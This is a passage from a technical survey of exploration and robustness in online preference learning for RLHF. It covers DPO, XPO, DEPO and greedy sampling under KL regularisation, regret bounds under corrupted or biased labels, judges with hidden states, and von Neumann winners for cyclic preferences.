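Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method, inverts this formula. Any policy π is optimal for the reward β log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)), so a policy can serve as its own reward model. DPO puts this reward into the BTL model and trains the policy to maximise the likelihood of the labels. Online DPO repeats this as new labels arrive, drawing both responses from the current policy.

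The penalty doesn't remove the trap. Suppose response a scores 1, response b scores 0, β is 0.05, and π_ref chooses a once in 22,026 draws. The best regularised policy chooses a almost always and has an objective value of 0.5, while π_ref has a value of almost 0. But nearly every pair drawn from π_ref is two copies of b, and the label on such a pair fits all policies equally well. If the learner starts at π_ref and changes its policy only when a label favours another one, it waits about 11,000 rounds on average before response a appears.

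Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. For small β, there is a two-response problem in which, with constant probability, online DPO stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds when β = 0.01.

### A bonus in the training objective

Their remedy, XPO, draws one response from the current policy and one from π_ref, and adds one term to DPO's loss. The next policy minimises

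α Σ log π(τ̃_i) − Σ log σ( β log(π(τ⁺)/π_ref(τ⁺)) − β log(π(τ⁻)/π_ref(τ⁻)) ).

The second sum is the DPO loss, where τ⁺ is the preferred response and τ⁻ the other. The first sum is the new term, and it favours policies that make each τ̃_i, the response drawn from π_ref in round i, less likely.

This is a form of optimism because the best regularised policy satisfies β log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) = r(τ) − V, where V is the highest achievable value of the objective for that prompt. The less likely a policy makes an ordinary response, the higher V is under its implied reward model.

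In the example, suppose the learner chooses between π_ref, which treats the two responses as equally good, and the policy that would be best if a scored 1 more than b. Both fit the uninformative labels equally well. The logarithm of b's probability is about 0 under π_ref and −10 under the other policy, so XPO switches to the other policy and produces a in the next round. If a is no better, each comparison of a with b raises that policy's DPO loss by 0.12 on average, relative to π_ref, while the bonus lowers its total by 10α. The learner can therefore correct the error only if α is below 0.012. In the theorem, α shrinks like 1/√T.

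The guarantee assumes that the policy class Π contains the best regularised policy and that β|log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ))| never exceeds a bound V_max. After T rounds, the best of XPO's policies falls short of the optimum by at most order

(V_max + R_max)·e^(2R_max)·√( C·log|Π| / T ), up to logarithmic factors,

where R_max is the largest possible reward. C is the coverability coefficient for whole trajectories instead of single state-action pairs. In the two-response example it is at most 2, and the bound has no factor of e^(1/β).

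The bound still contains e^(2R_max), which becomes e^(4R_max) when the bound is converted to a number of labels. This term is about 55 for R_max = 1 and about 485 million for R_max = 5. SE-POPO, from *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, avoids this exponential. C can also be large, as in the earlier example with 20 binary choices.

The theorem covers episodes of many steps, but only if the starting state is the environment's only source of randomness. Text generation satisfies this condition because adding a token to a response has a fixed result. With random transitions, the identity behind the bonus no longer holds for each trajectory. The bonus also makes the training problem non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect the problem to become harder to solve as β shrinks.

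In a proof-of-concept experiment, XPO matched DPO variants that used passive or heuristic exploration, with much less preference data. The conference version, *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2025), describes its focus as purely theoretical. In the SE-POPO experiments described earlier, XPO only slightly outperformed DPO.

### A bonus based on past comparisons

XPO's bonus doesn't measure how much the learner already knows about a particular pair of responses. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure this with the width from the linear algorithms. Their method, DEPO, represents each response by 512 numbers computed from the language model's last layer. It adds the width, γ_t‖ψ‖_{V_t⁻¹}, to the estimated score difference inside a win-rate bonus like SE-POPO's. Here ψ is the pair's feature difference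 and V_t is the design matrix.

For linear rewards, their bound on preference regret contains a term of order e^(O(S))·d√T, where S bounds the norm of the parameter. When the comparisons cover every direction, meaning that all eigenvalues of the expected value of ψψᵀ are at least γ, they replace d√T with √(dT/γ) + √d/γ² and present this as an improvement. However, they also assume that ψ has norm at most 1, so the d eigenvalues sum to at most 1 and γ is at most 1/d. Therefore √(dT/γ) is at least d√T, and the new bound is never better in order than the old one.

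The experiments are more favourable. After three rounds of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DEPO won 41.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, ahead of SE-POPO (40.1%), XPO and DPO. On easy programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where test results supplied the labels, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 62.5% with DEPO and 57.6–58.4% with the other three methods. The benefit depends on careful tuning, since doubling the exploration weight lowered the win rate on new prompts from the training distribution from 74.1% to 72.4%, about the same as DPO's 72.5%.

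The width itself probably doesn't produce these gains. The implementation evaluates the bonus on stored pairs, whose width doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so the width affects only how strongly each pair influences the update. Zhang and colleagues scale the width so that it adds 0.02 inside the logistic function for a typical pair. Since the slope of that function changes by at most a factor of e per unit, this changes the pair's influence by at most about 2%.

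### How a penalty can do the exploring

The case against optimism uses the same regularised objective. The papers on greedy sampling write η for 1/β, so a small η means a strong penalty, and they assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the learner fits a reward function by maximum likelihood and computes the best regularised policy for it. It then compares one response from that policy with one from π_ref. It adds no optimism bonus, and its regret grows only like log T.

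Two effects make this possible. The first is that the best regularised policy is random and changes smoothly with the rewards, so small errors in the rewards reduce the objective only slightly. Suppose there are two responses, π_ref chooses each half the time, η is 1, and one response scores 0.5 more than the other. A learner that estimates the gap as 0.3 loses 0.0048 in the objective, and one that estimates it as 0.4 loses 0.0012, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Squared errors typically shrink like 1/t, so their total grows like log T. Without the penalty, the loss can be proportional to the error itself, which shrinks like 1/√t, so the total grows like √T. Optimistic algorithms had already achieved log T for the regularised objective, so the faster rate comes from the objective rather than from greediness.

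The second effect replaces deliberate exploration. The best regularised policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(ηr), then divides by a normalising constant between 1 and e^η, so every probability stays within a factor of e^η of its starting value. With η = 1, a response that π_ref produces 10% of the time never falls below about 3.7%, however low its estimated reward.

This solves the learner's problem in the first example. If π_ref chooses A and B equally often as the opponent, half of all pairs compare A with B whatever the learner's own policy does, so five unlucky labels no longer matter in the long run.

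Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, use the same fact to remove the eluder dimension from the bound. Any two candidate policies give a response probabilities that differ by at most a factor of e^(2η), so data collected under old policies remain useful for judging a new one. The expected squared error under the new policy is at most e^(2η) times its average under the old ones, and that average is of order log(NT/δ)/t, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. Summing over rounds gives regret of order

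η·e^(2η)·log T·log(NT/δ).

As in other methods that use a reference policy, this regret counts only the learner's own response, not the one drawn from π_ref.

### What the penalty costs

The earlier example of 100 trajectories, at most one of which scores 1, has an eluder dimension of 100. Suppose one trajectory does score 1, and π_ref chooses each of the 100 equally often. The table shows the best regularised policy for several values of η.

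| η | η·e^(2η) | How often the best regularised policy picks the good trajectory | Loss in the objective from staying at π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 2.7% | 0.007 |
| 5 | 110,000 | 60% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 4.9 billion | 99.5% | 0.53 |
| 50 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁵ | almost 100% | 0.90 |

At η = 1, a learner that ignores the good trajectory has very little regularised regret, because even a policy computed with knowledge of which trajectory is good picks it only 2.7% of the time. The average score, however, is 0.97 below the maximum in every episode. At larger η, finding the good trajectory matters, but the bound worsens quickly. The factor e^(2η) alone grows from about 7 at η = 1 to about 22,000 at η = 5.

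Actual training often uses weak penalties. The DEPO experiments use β = 0.03, so η is about 33 and e^(2η) is about 10²⁹. InstructGPT was trained with β = 0.02, which corresponds to the last row. If rewards vary by more than 1, the exponent grows in proportion.

This agrees with the lower bound for online DPO, which is exponential in 1/β and therefore in η. Wang and colleagues also analyse an optimistic algorithm for the same problem. Its regret is of order ηd or √(dT), whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the eluder dimension and T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, greedy sampling has the better bound when d exceeds e^(2η)·log T. For 100,000 rounds, this threshold is about 85 at η = 1 and about 250,000 at η = 5.

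Simulations show the same trade-off. Wu and colleagues tested six actions with η = 1, and greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than the optimistic methods. Wang and colleagues varied η from 0.5 to 2,000 in a small problem with numerical rewards. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than the optimistic algorithm for small and moderate η, but the optimistic algorithm had lower regret once η was large enough. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor in the greedy bound is necessary.

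### Ranking the best response first

A learner may identify the best response long before it estimates the probabilities of all the others correctly. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) therefore measures temperature-zero regret, the reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted model ranks first. Under certain conditions, the total regret of greedy learning by this measure stays bounded however long it runs.

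The main condition is that, under every candidate reward function, the best response to each prompt beats all others by at least a fixed margin. A function that ranks the wrong response first on a noticeable share of prompts then predicts the labels worse by a fixed amount. The probability that it still fits the labels best falls exponentially with the number of labels, and the sum of these probabilities is finite.

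The condition excludes most standard models. If one candidate function can change gradually into another without leaving the class, and the two rank different responses first, some function in between must have a tie for first or a very small lead. A class without gaps can therefore satisfy the condition only if all its members agree on the best response. The class of linear rewards with parameters up to a given norm fails because it includes the function that scores everything 0. The theorem still applies to suitable finite lists of candidates.

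Kang's simulation used a linear class that violates the condition, although the true reward function had a margin of 0.27. With η between 1 and 3, the fitted model still ranked the best response first for almost all prompts well before round 100. Regret can therefore stay bounded even when the theorem's assumptions don't hold, at least in a small problem with six actions.

The bound's constant also grows exponentially with η and is larger when π_ref rarely produces the best response. Temperature-zero regret doesn't count the responses shown to the judge, which still come from the randomised policy. In the example with 100 trajectories and η = 1, people would still see the good trajectory only 2.7% of the time.

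### Without the penalty, and over many steps

None of these greedy guarantees covers the original problem, in which the learner maximises expected score and the environment may be random. The example with policies A and B is a special case of that problem, so a learner that only follows its estimates cannot have sublinear regret in general. The learner needs some form of exploration, but not necessarily optimism, since RPO's random draws also prevent it from getting stuck.

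Weakening the penalty until the two objectives nearly agree makes the regret bound too large to be useful. With 100 trajectories, the best regularised policy picks the good one 90% of the time at η = 6.8, where the bound's factor of η·e^(2η) is already about five million. Wu and colleagues leave multi-step problems to future work. In a deterministic environment, whole trajectories can be treated as responses, but if each of H steps can add 1 to the score, the factor becomes η·H²·e^(2ηH), because both the regret and the effective η scale with H.

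These bounds can still be far too pessimistic about greedy learning. Suppose an episode consists of 20 binary choices, each correct choice adds 1/20 to the score, and π_ref chooses at random. For the best regularised policy to make each choice correctly 90% of the time, η must be about 44, which makes e^(2η) about 10³⁸. But two random trajectories differ in about ten choices on average, so a learner can soon estimate the value of every choice from the labels without a bonus. If instead only one exact sequence of 20 choices earns a reward, π_ref finds it about once in a million episodes, and a greedy learner has nothing to guide its choices until then.

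## What happens when the labels do not follow the assumed model?

A confidence set contains the true parameter with high probability only if the labels come from the assumed model. The proofs allow for random noise, which averages out as comparisons accumulate. Systematic errors persist, so the set still shrinks at its usual rate but around a wrong parameter, and it can eventually exclude the best policy.

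### Reversing three labels in ten

Suppose policies A and B each always produce the same trajectory, described by a single feature that is 0 for A and 1 for B, and w* = 1. B scores 1 more than A, so the judge prefers B 73.1% of the time. A faulty interface then reverses 30% of all labels before they reach the learner. It may reverse labels at random, or only those that favour B.

The table uses the likelihood-ratio set with W = 5 and δ = 0.05, as in the earlier example of 73 wins. We assume that the number of recorded wins equals its expected value.

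| Reversed labels | B's recorded win rate | Estimate of w | Comparisons until the set excludes w* | Comparisons until the set excludes B as the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 1 | never | never |
| 30%, at random | 59.2% | 0.37 | about 265 | never |
| 30%, all favouring B | 43.1% | −0.28 | about 50 | about 1,400 |

If labels are reversed at random, the learner estimates the wrong parameter but still finds the right policy. With one-sided reversals, LPbRL would drop B after about 1,400 comparisons, play A against itself and lose 1 in every episode. Comparing A with itself gives no feature difference to learn from, so the learner would not recover even if someone repaired the interface.

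When the model is wrong, maximum likelihood converges to the parameter whose predictions are closest to the truth in KL divergence, as *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) notes. The fit reproduces the recorded win rate if there is only one pair of trajectories, but with several pairs it has to trade off errors between them. For example, if 30% of labels are reversed at random, every recorded win rate stays below 70%, while the logistic curve rises towards 100%. The fitted parameter then depends on which pairs the learner has compared.

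A learner that knows the reversal rate can replace σ(z) with 0.3 + 0.4σ(z) and recover w* = 1. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proves more generally that a loss that models the reversals has the same minimiser on the corrupted data as the ordinary loss has on clean data. The corrected estimate is less precise, and in the example the learner needs about 7.7 times as many labels to match the precision it would have without reversals. The learner also needs to know the reversal rate, because a win rate of 59.2% fits w = 1 with 30% reversals exactly as well as w = 0.37 with none.

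### A limited number of false labels

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study one-step comparisons with an adversary who sees the chosen pair and the judge's answer and can reverse up to C of the T labels. Their algorithm, RCDB, selects pairs by the same rule as MaxPair-UCB but weights each comparison by

min( 1, α/‖x‖_{V⁻¹} ),

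where x is the feature difference and V is the weighted design matrix. A label in an uncertain direction moves the estimate most, so a false label does the most damage there. The weight limits the effect of any one label to α, measured in the norm of V, and C false labels can therefore shift the estimate by at most αC. RCDB adds αC to its confidence radius and sets α in proportion to 1/C, which stops the radius from growing with C. In return, it learns more slowly in uncertain directions. The regret is of order

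κd√T + κdC, up to logarithmic factors.

With ten features, 10,000 rounds and 100 false labels, the two terms are equal. The weights come from *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022), which proved the corresponding rate, d√T + dC, for numerical rewards.

Di and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for a link function that is equally flat everywhere. For the logistic link, a second version of RCDB removes κ from the √T term but not from the term with C. An adversary can wait for a pair with very different scores, where reversing the label is most misleading. At a score difference of 5, the judge picks the worse trajectory once in 149 comparisons. One reversed label therefore adds as many errors as 149 honest comparisons would.

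RCDB needs an upper limit, set in advance, on the number of false labels C. If the adversary exceeds this limit, the only guarantee is the trivial regret bound of order T. A limit of √T doesn't change the order of the regret on clean labels, but a much higher limit increases it. If the adversary sees the chosen pair, no algorithm that is near-optimal on clean labels can also guarantee sublinear regret when C is well above √T.

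### Several imperfect judges

Shi and colleagues extend the analysis to episodes with many steps and to M sources of labels, such as annotators, experts and reward models. All M sources label the same pair of trajectories, one from the learner's policy and one from the fixed reference policy. Each source may deviate from an ideal judge in every episode, but the absolute differences between its preference probabilities and the ideal judge's add up to at most ω over K episodes.

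For linear scores with d features and known dynamics, they give a regret bound of order d√(K/M) + dω, up to logarithmic factors. If the learner must also estimate a linear transition model with D features, the bound becomes

d√(K/M) + ω(d + HD) + H√(D³K).

They also prove that no algorithm can do better than order max(√(K/M), ω) in the worst case. The ω term comes from a one-step problem with two actions. One action beats the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/K and the other with probability 1/2, but every source answers at random. A source deviates by ω/K only when the learner plays the better action, so it stays within its budget. The labels carry no information about which action is better, so the learner plays the wrong one half the time on average, for a regret of ω/2.

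In the bound for known dynamics, label noise matters more than bias as long as ω is below √(K/M). With K = 10,000 episodes and M = 4 sources, this threshold is 50, or an average deviation of 0.5 percentage points per label. With 100 sources, it falls to 10, or 0.1 percentage points per label. Adding sources averages out the noise but not a bias that they share, so even a small bias becomes the main problem as the number of sources grows.

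The algorithm gives less weight to episodes whose pair the current models disagree about strongly. It then keeps every preference function whose weighted squared distance from the fit is at most of order

(d log N)/M + ωd,

plus a small term because it uses only a sample of the past data. N is the covering number of the preference class, and d is now its eluder dimension. The first term allows for noise and the second for bias. By the usual regret argument, however, the second term would add d√(ωK) to the regret, which is more than dω. An additive cost requires weights tuned to the budget so that the radius doesn't grow with it, as in RCDB.

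Ignoring the bias can greatly increase regret. Shi and colleagues show that an optimistic learner that pools all labels equally and allows only for noise can have regret of order ω√K. For K = 10,000 and ω = 50, ω√K is 5,000, while each term of the lower bound with four sources is 50.

If a faulty interface reverses a fixed share of labels, the total error eventually exceeds any such budget. In the first example, random reversals change B's win rate by 13.9 percentage points in every comparison, so ω is 0.139K. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against every error of that total size, although some errors, including these random reversals, leave the best policy unchanged.

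### Judges with hidden states

The label may also depend on something the learner can't see. In Kausik and colleagues' model, the rater has an internal state u_h at each step, such as amusement or confidence that a text is becoming coherent. This state can depend on the whole episode so far, including earlier internal states, and it affects the reward r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h). At each of p chosen steps, the rater gives feedback by comparing the two runs' rewards at that step.

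To make the problem learnable, they assume that the internal state is a fixed function of the visible history, u_h = g_h(τ_h), and that g_h belongs to a known class. The conditions of their reduction on rewards, transitions and the link still apply. The reward is then a function of visible states and actions,

f_h(τ_h) = r_h(s_h, g_h(τ_h), a_h),

and the learner can build a confidence set for f_h without ever identifying the internal states. With one label per episode, the regret is of order (|S|√(H|A|) + √(d_E·d_C))√T, where d_E and d_C are the eluder dimension and the logarithm of the covering number for score differences.

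The assumption covers a rater who gets bored by a repetitive text, but not one who was already tired before reading it. Suppose a rater pays attention with probability 1/2, following the BTL model with w = 5, and otherwise flips a coin. No single w then fits all the pairs, because those with a feature difference of 1 have a win rate of 74.7%, which implies w = 1.08, while those with a difference of 0.2 have a win rate of 61.6%, which implies w = 2.35.

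Even if the assumption holds, the class can be too large to learn. Kausik and colleagues give the example of a combination lock whose internal state records whether every digit so far is correct. With five digits, ten options per digit and feedback only at the end, there are 100,000 combinations, and any algorithm that receives scores for single runs has regret of order at least √(100,000·T). With feedback after every digit, the learner can find the digits one at a time.

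### Preferences without scores

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test for whether BTL scores can represent a set of preferences. The test adds up the log-odds of each comparison, log(p/(1 − p)), around a cycle of trajectories. Scores exist if and only if this sum is zero for every cycle. The inattentive rater's preferences fail this test. For three trajectories with features 1, 0.5 and 0, each neighbouring comparison has log-odds of 0.91, so the comparison between the first and last should have log-odds of 1.81, but it has 1.08.

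That rater still ranks the three trajectories consistently, so scores with the right order exist even though BTL scores don't. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a score can put every pair in the right order if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. Three raters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB create a cycle. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

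Fitting BTL scores to cyclic preferences can reverse a comparison. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. If the learner compares all pairs equally often, the fitted scores are 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B. The model then predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, when C actually beats A 60% of the time. If the learner then compares only A and C, C's fitted score eventually exceeds A's, although the judge's preferences have not changed.

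A BTL fit can also mislead when the preferences contain no cycle. In an example from *AnyRank* (2026), a robot policy with average performance 0.85 loses about 70% of comparisons to one that succeeds completely 70% of the time and otherwise fails. The fit ranks the second policy higher, and more data increases the statistical confidence in that ranking.

### The von Neumann winner

When no score exists, the learner can instead aim for the von Neumann winner, the policy (possibly randomised) that wins at least half the time against every other policy.

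In the cycle above, the von Neumann winner plays A and B with probability 1/6 each and C with probability 2/3. A BTL model fit to equally frequent comparisons would choose A, which loses to C. If scores exist and the environment is deterministic, the von Neumann winner is the policy with the highest score. With random transitions, the von Neumann winner and the policy with the highest expected score can differ, as in the earlier example where the policy with the higher expected score won only 38% of comparisons.

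Wang and colleagues find an approximate von Neumann winner by treating the problem as a game on two independent copies of the environment, with one player controlling each. Their algorithm keeps every preference function and transition model whose likelihood is close to the maximum and uses this set to solve the game optimistically. For many standard environments, the number of episodes needed is of order

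( d_P·n·log N_P + d_M·log N_M )/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

N_P and N_M are the numbers of candidate transition models and preference functions, and d_P and d_M measure the complexity of these two classes using eluder dimensions. The algorithm runs n exploration policies per round. No other policy then beats the resulting policy more than 1/2 + ε/2 of the time.

The bound doesn't need a link function, but it is useful only if the preference class isn't too complex. The five-step environment with two states and two actions has 1,024 trajectories and about 524,000 pairs. If every pair can have its own win probability, d_M and log N_M are both at least of that order, and the bound's second term is about 3 × 10¹³ for ε = 0.1.

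The problem is much easier if the judge looks only at the final state, as when someone inspects a kitchen after a robot has cleaned it. Each player can then run a standard algorithm for environments whose rewards change from episode to episode, since the value of a final state depends on what the opponent currently does. One player receives the label as its reward, and the other receives 1 minus the label. When there are few states and actions, this is computationally efficient and takes on the order of |S|²|A|H³/ε² episodes, or 100,000 in the five-step environment. For linear MDPs, Wang and colleagues obtain a rate of d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷ episodes, so halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by 128.

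### Gradual losses and outright failures

Methods that learn win probabilities directly handle random reversals well. If an interface reverses a share ρ of labels at random, every policy's average winning margin is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ, which preserves its sign if ρ is below one half. PbOP, the algorithm for general preference functions, therefore has the same target if its class contains the recorded preferences. For ρ = 0.3, its regret bound in terms of the true margins grows by a factor of 2.5. One-sided reversals can change the sign of a margin, and PbOP then learns the wrong target.

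RCDB's bound gets worse in proportion to its allowance for false labels and doesn't apply if they exceed that allowance. P2R, the interface that turns comparisons into rewards, discards reward functions that don't fit the judge's average answer and makes no allowance for bias. In the earlier example with ten features, κ = 5.1 and a tolerated reward error of 0.1, a persistent bias of about 0.15 percentage points can make P2R discard the true reward function. Repeating the questions doesn't help, because the bias is the same each time.

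A judge who never makes mistakes also breaks the guarantees for expected score. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the judge always prefers final state A to B, and B to C. Scores of 0.5, 0 and −1 for A, B and C fit these answers perfectly, and so do scores of 1, 0 and −0.5. A policy that reaches A and C equally often is worse than one that always reaches B under the first set of scores, but better under the second. Even unlimited data cannot settle which policy is better, because the answers contain no information about the sizes of the gaps between scores.

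Some biases fit the BTL model perfectly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives the example of a rater who systematically favours concise answers or familiar formats. If this preference adds a fixed amount to each trajectory's score, the log-odds still sum to zero around every cycle, and the confidence set has its usual guarantee for the biased scores. Detecting the bias requires information beyond the comparisons.
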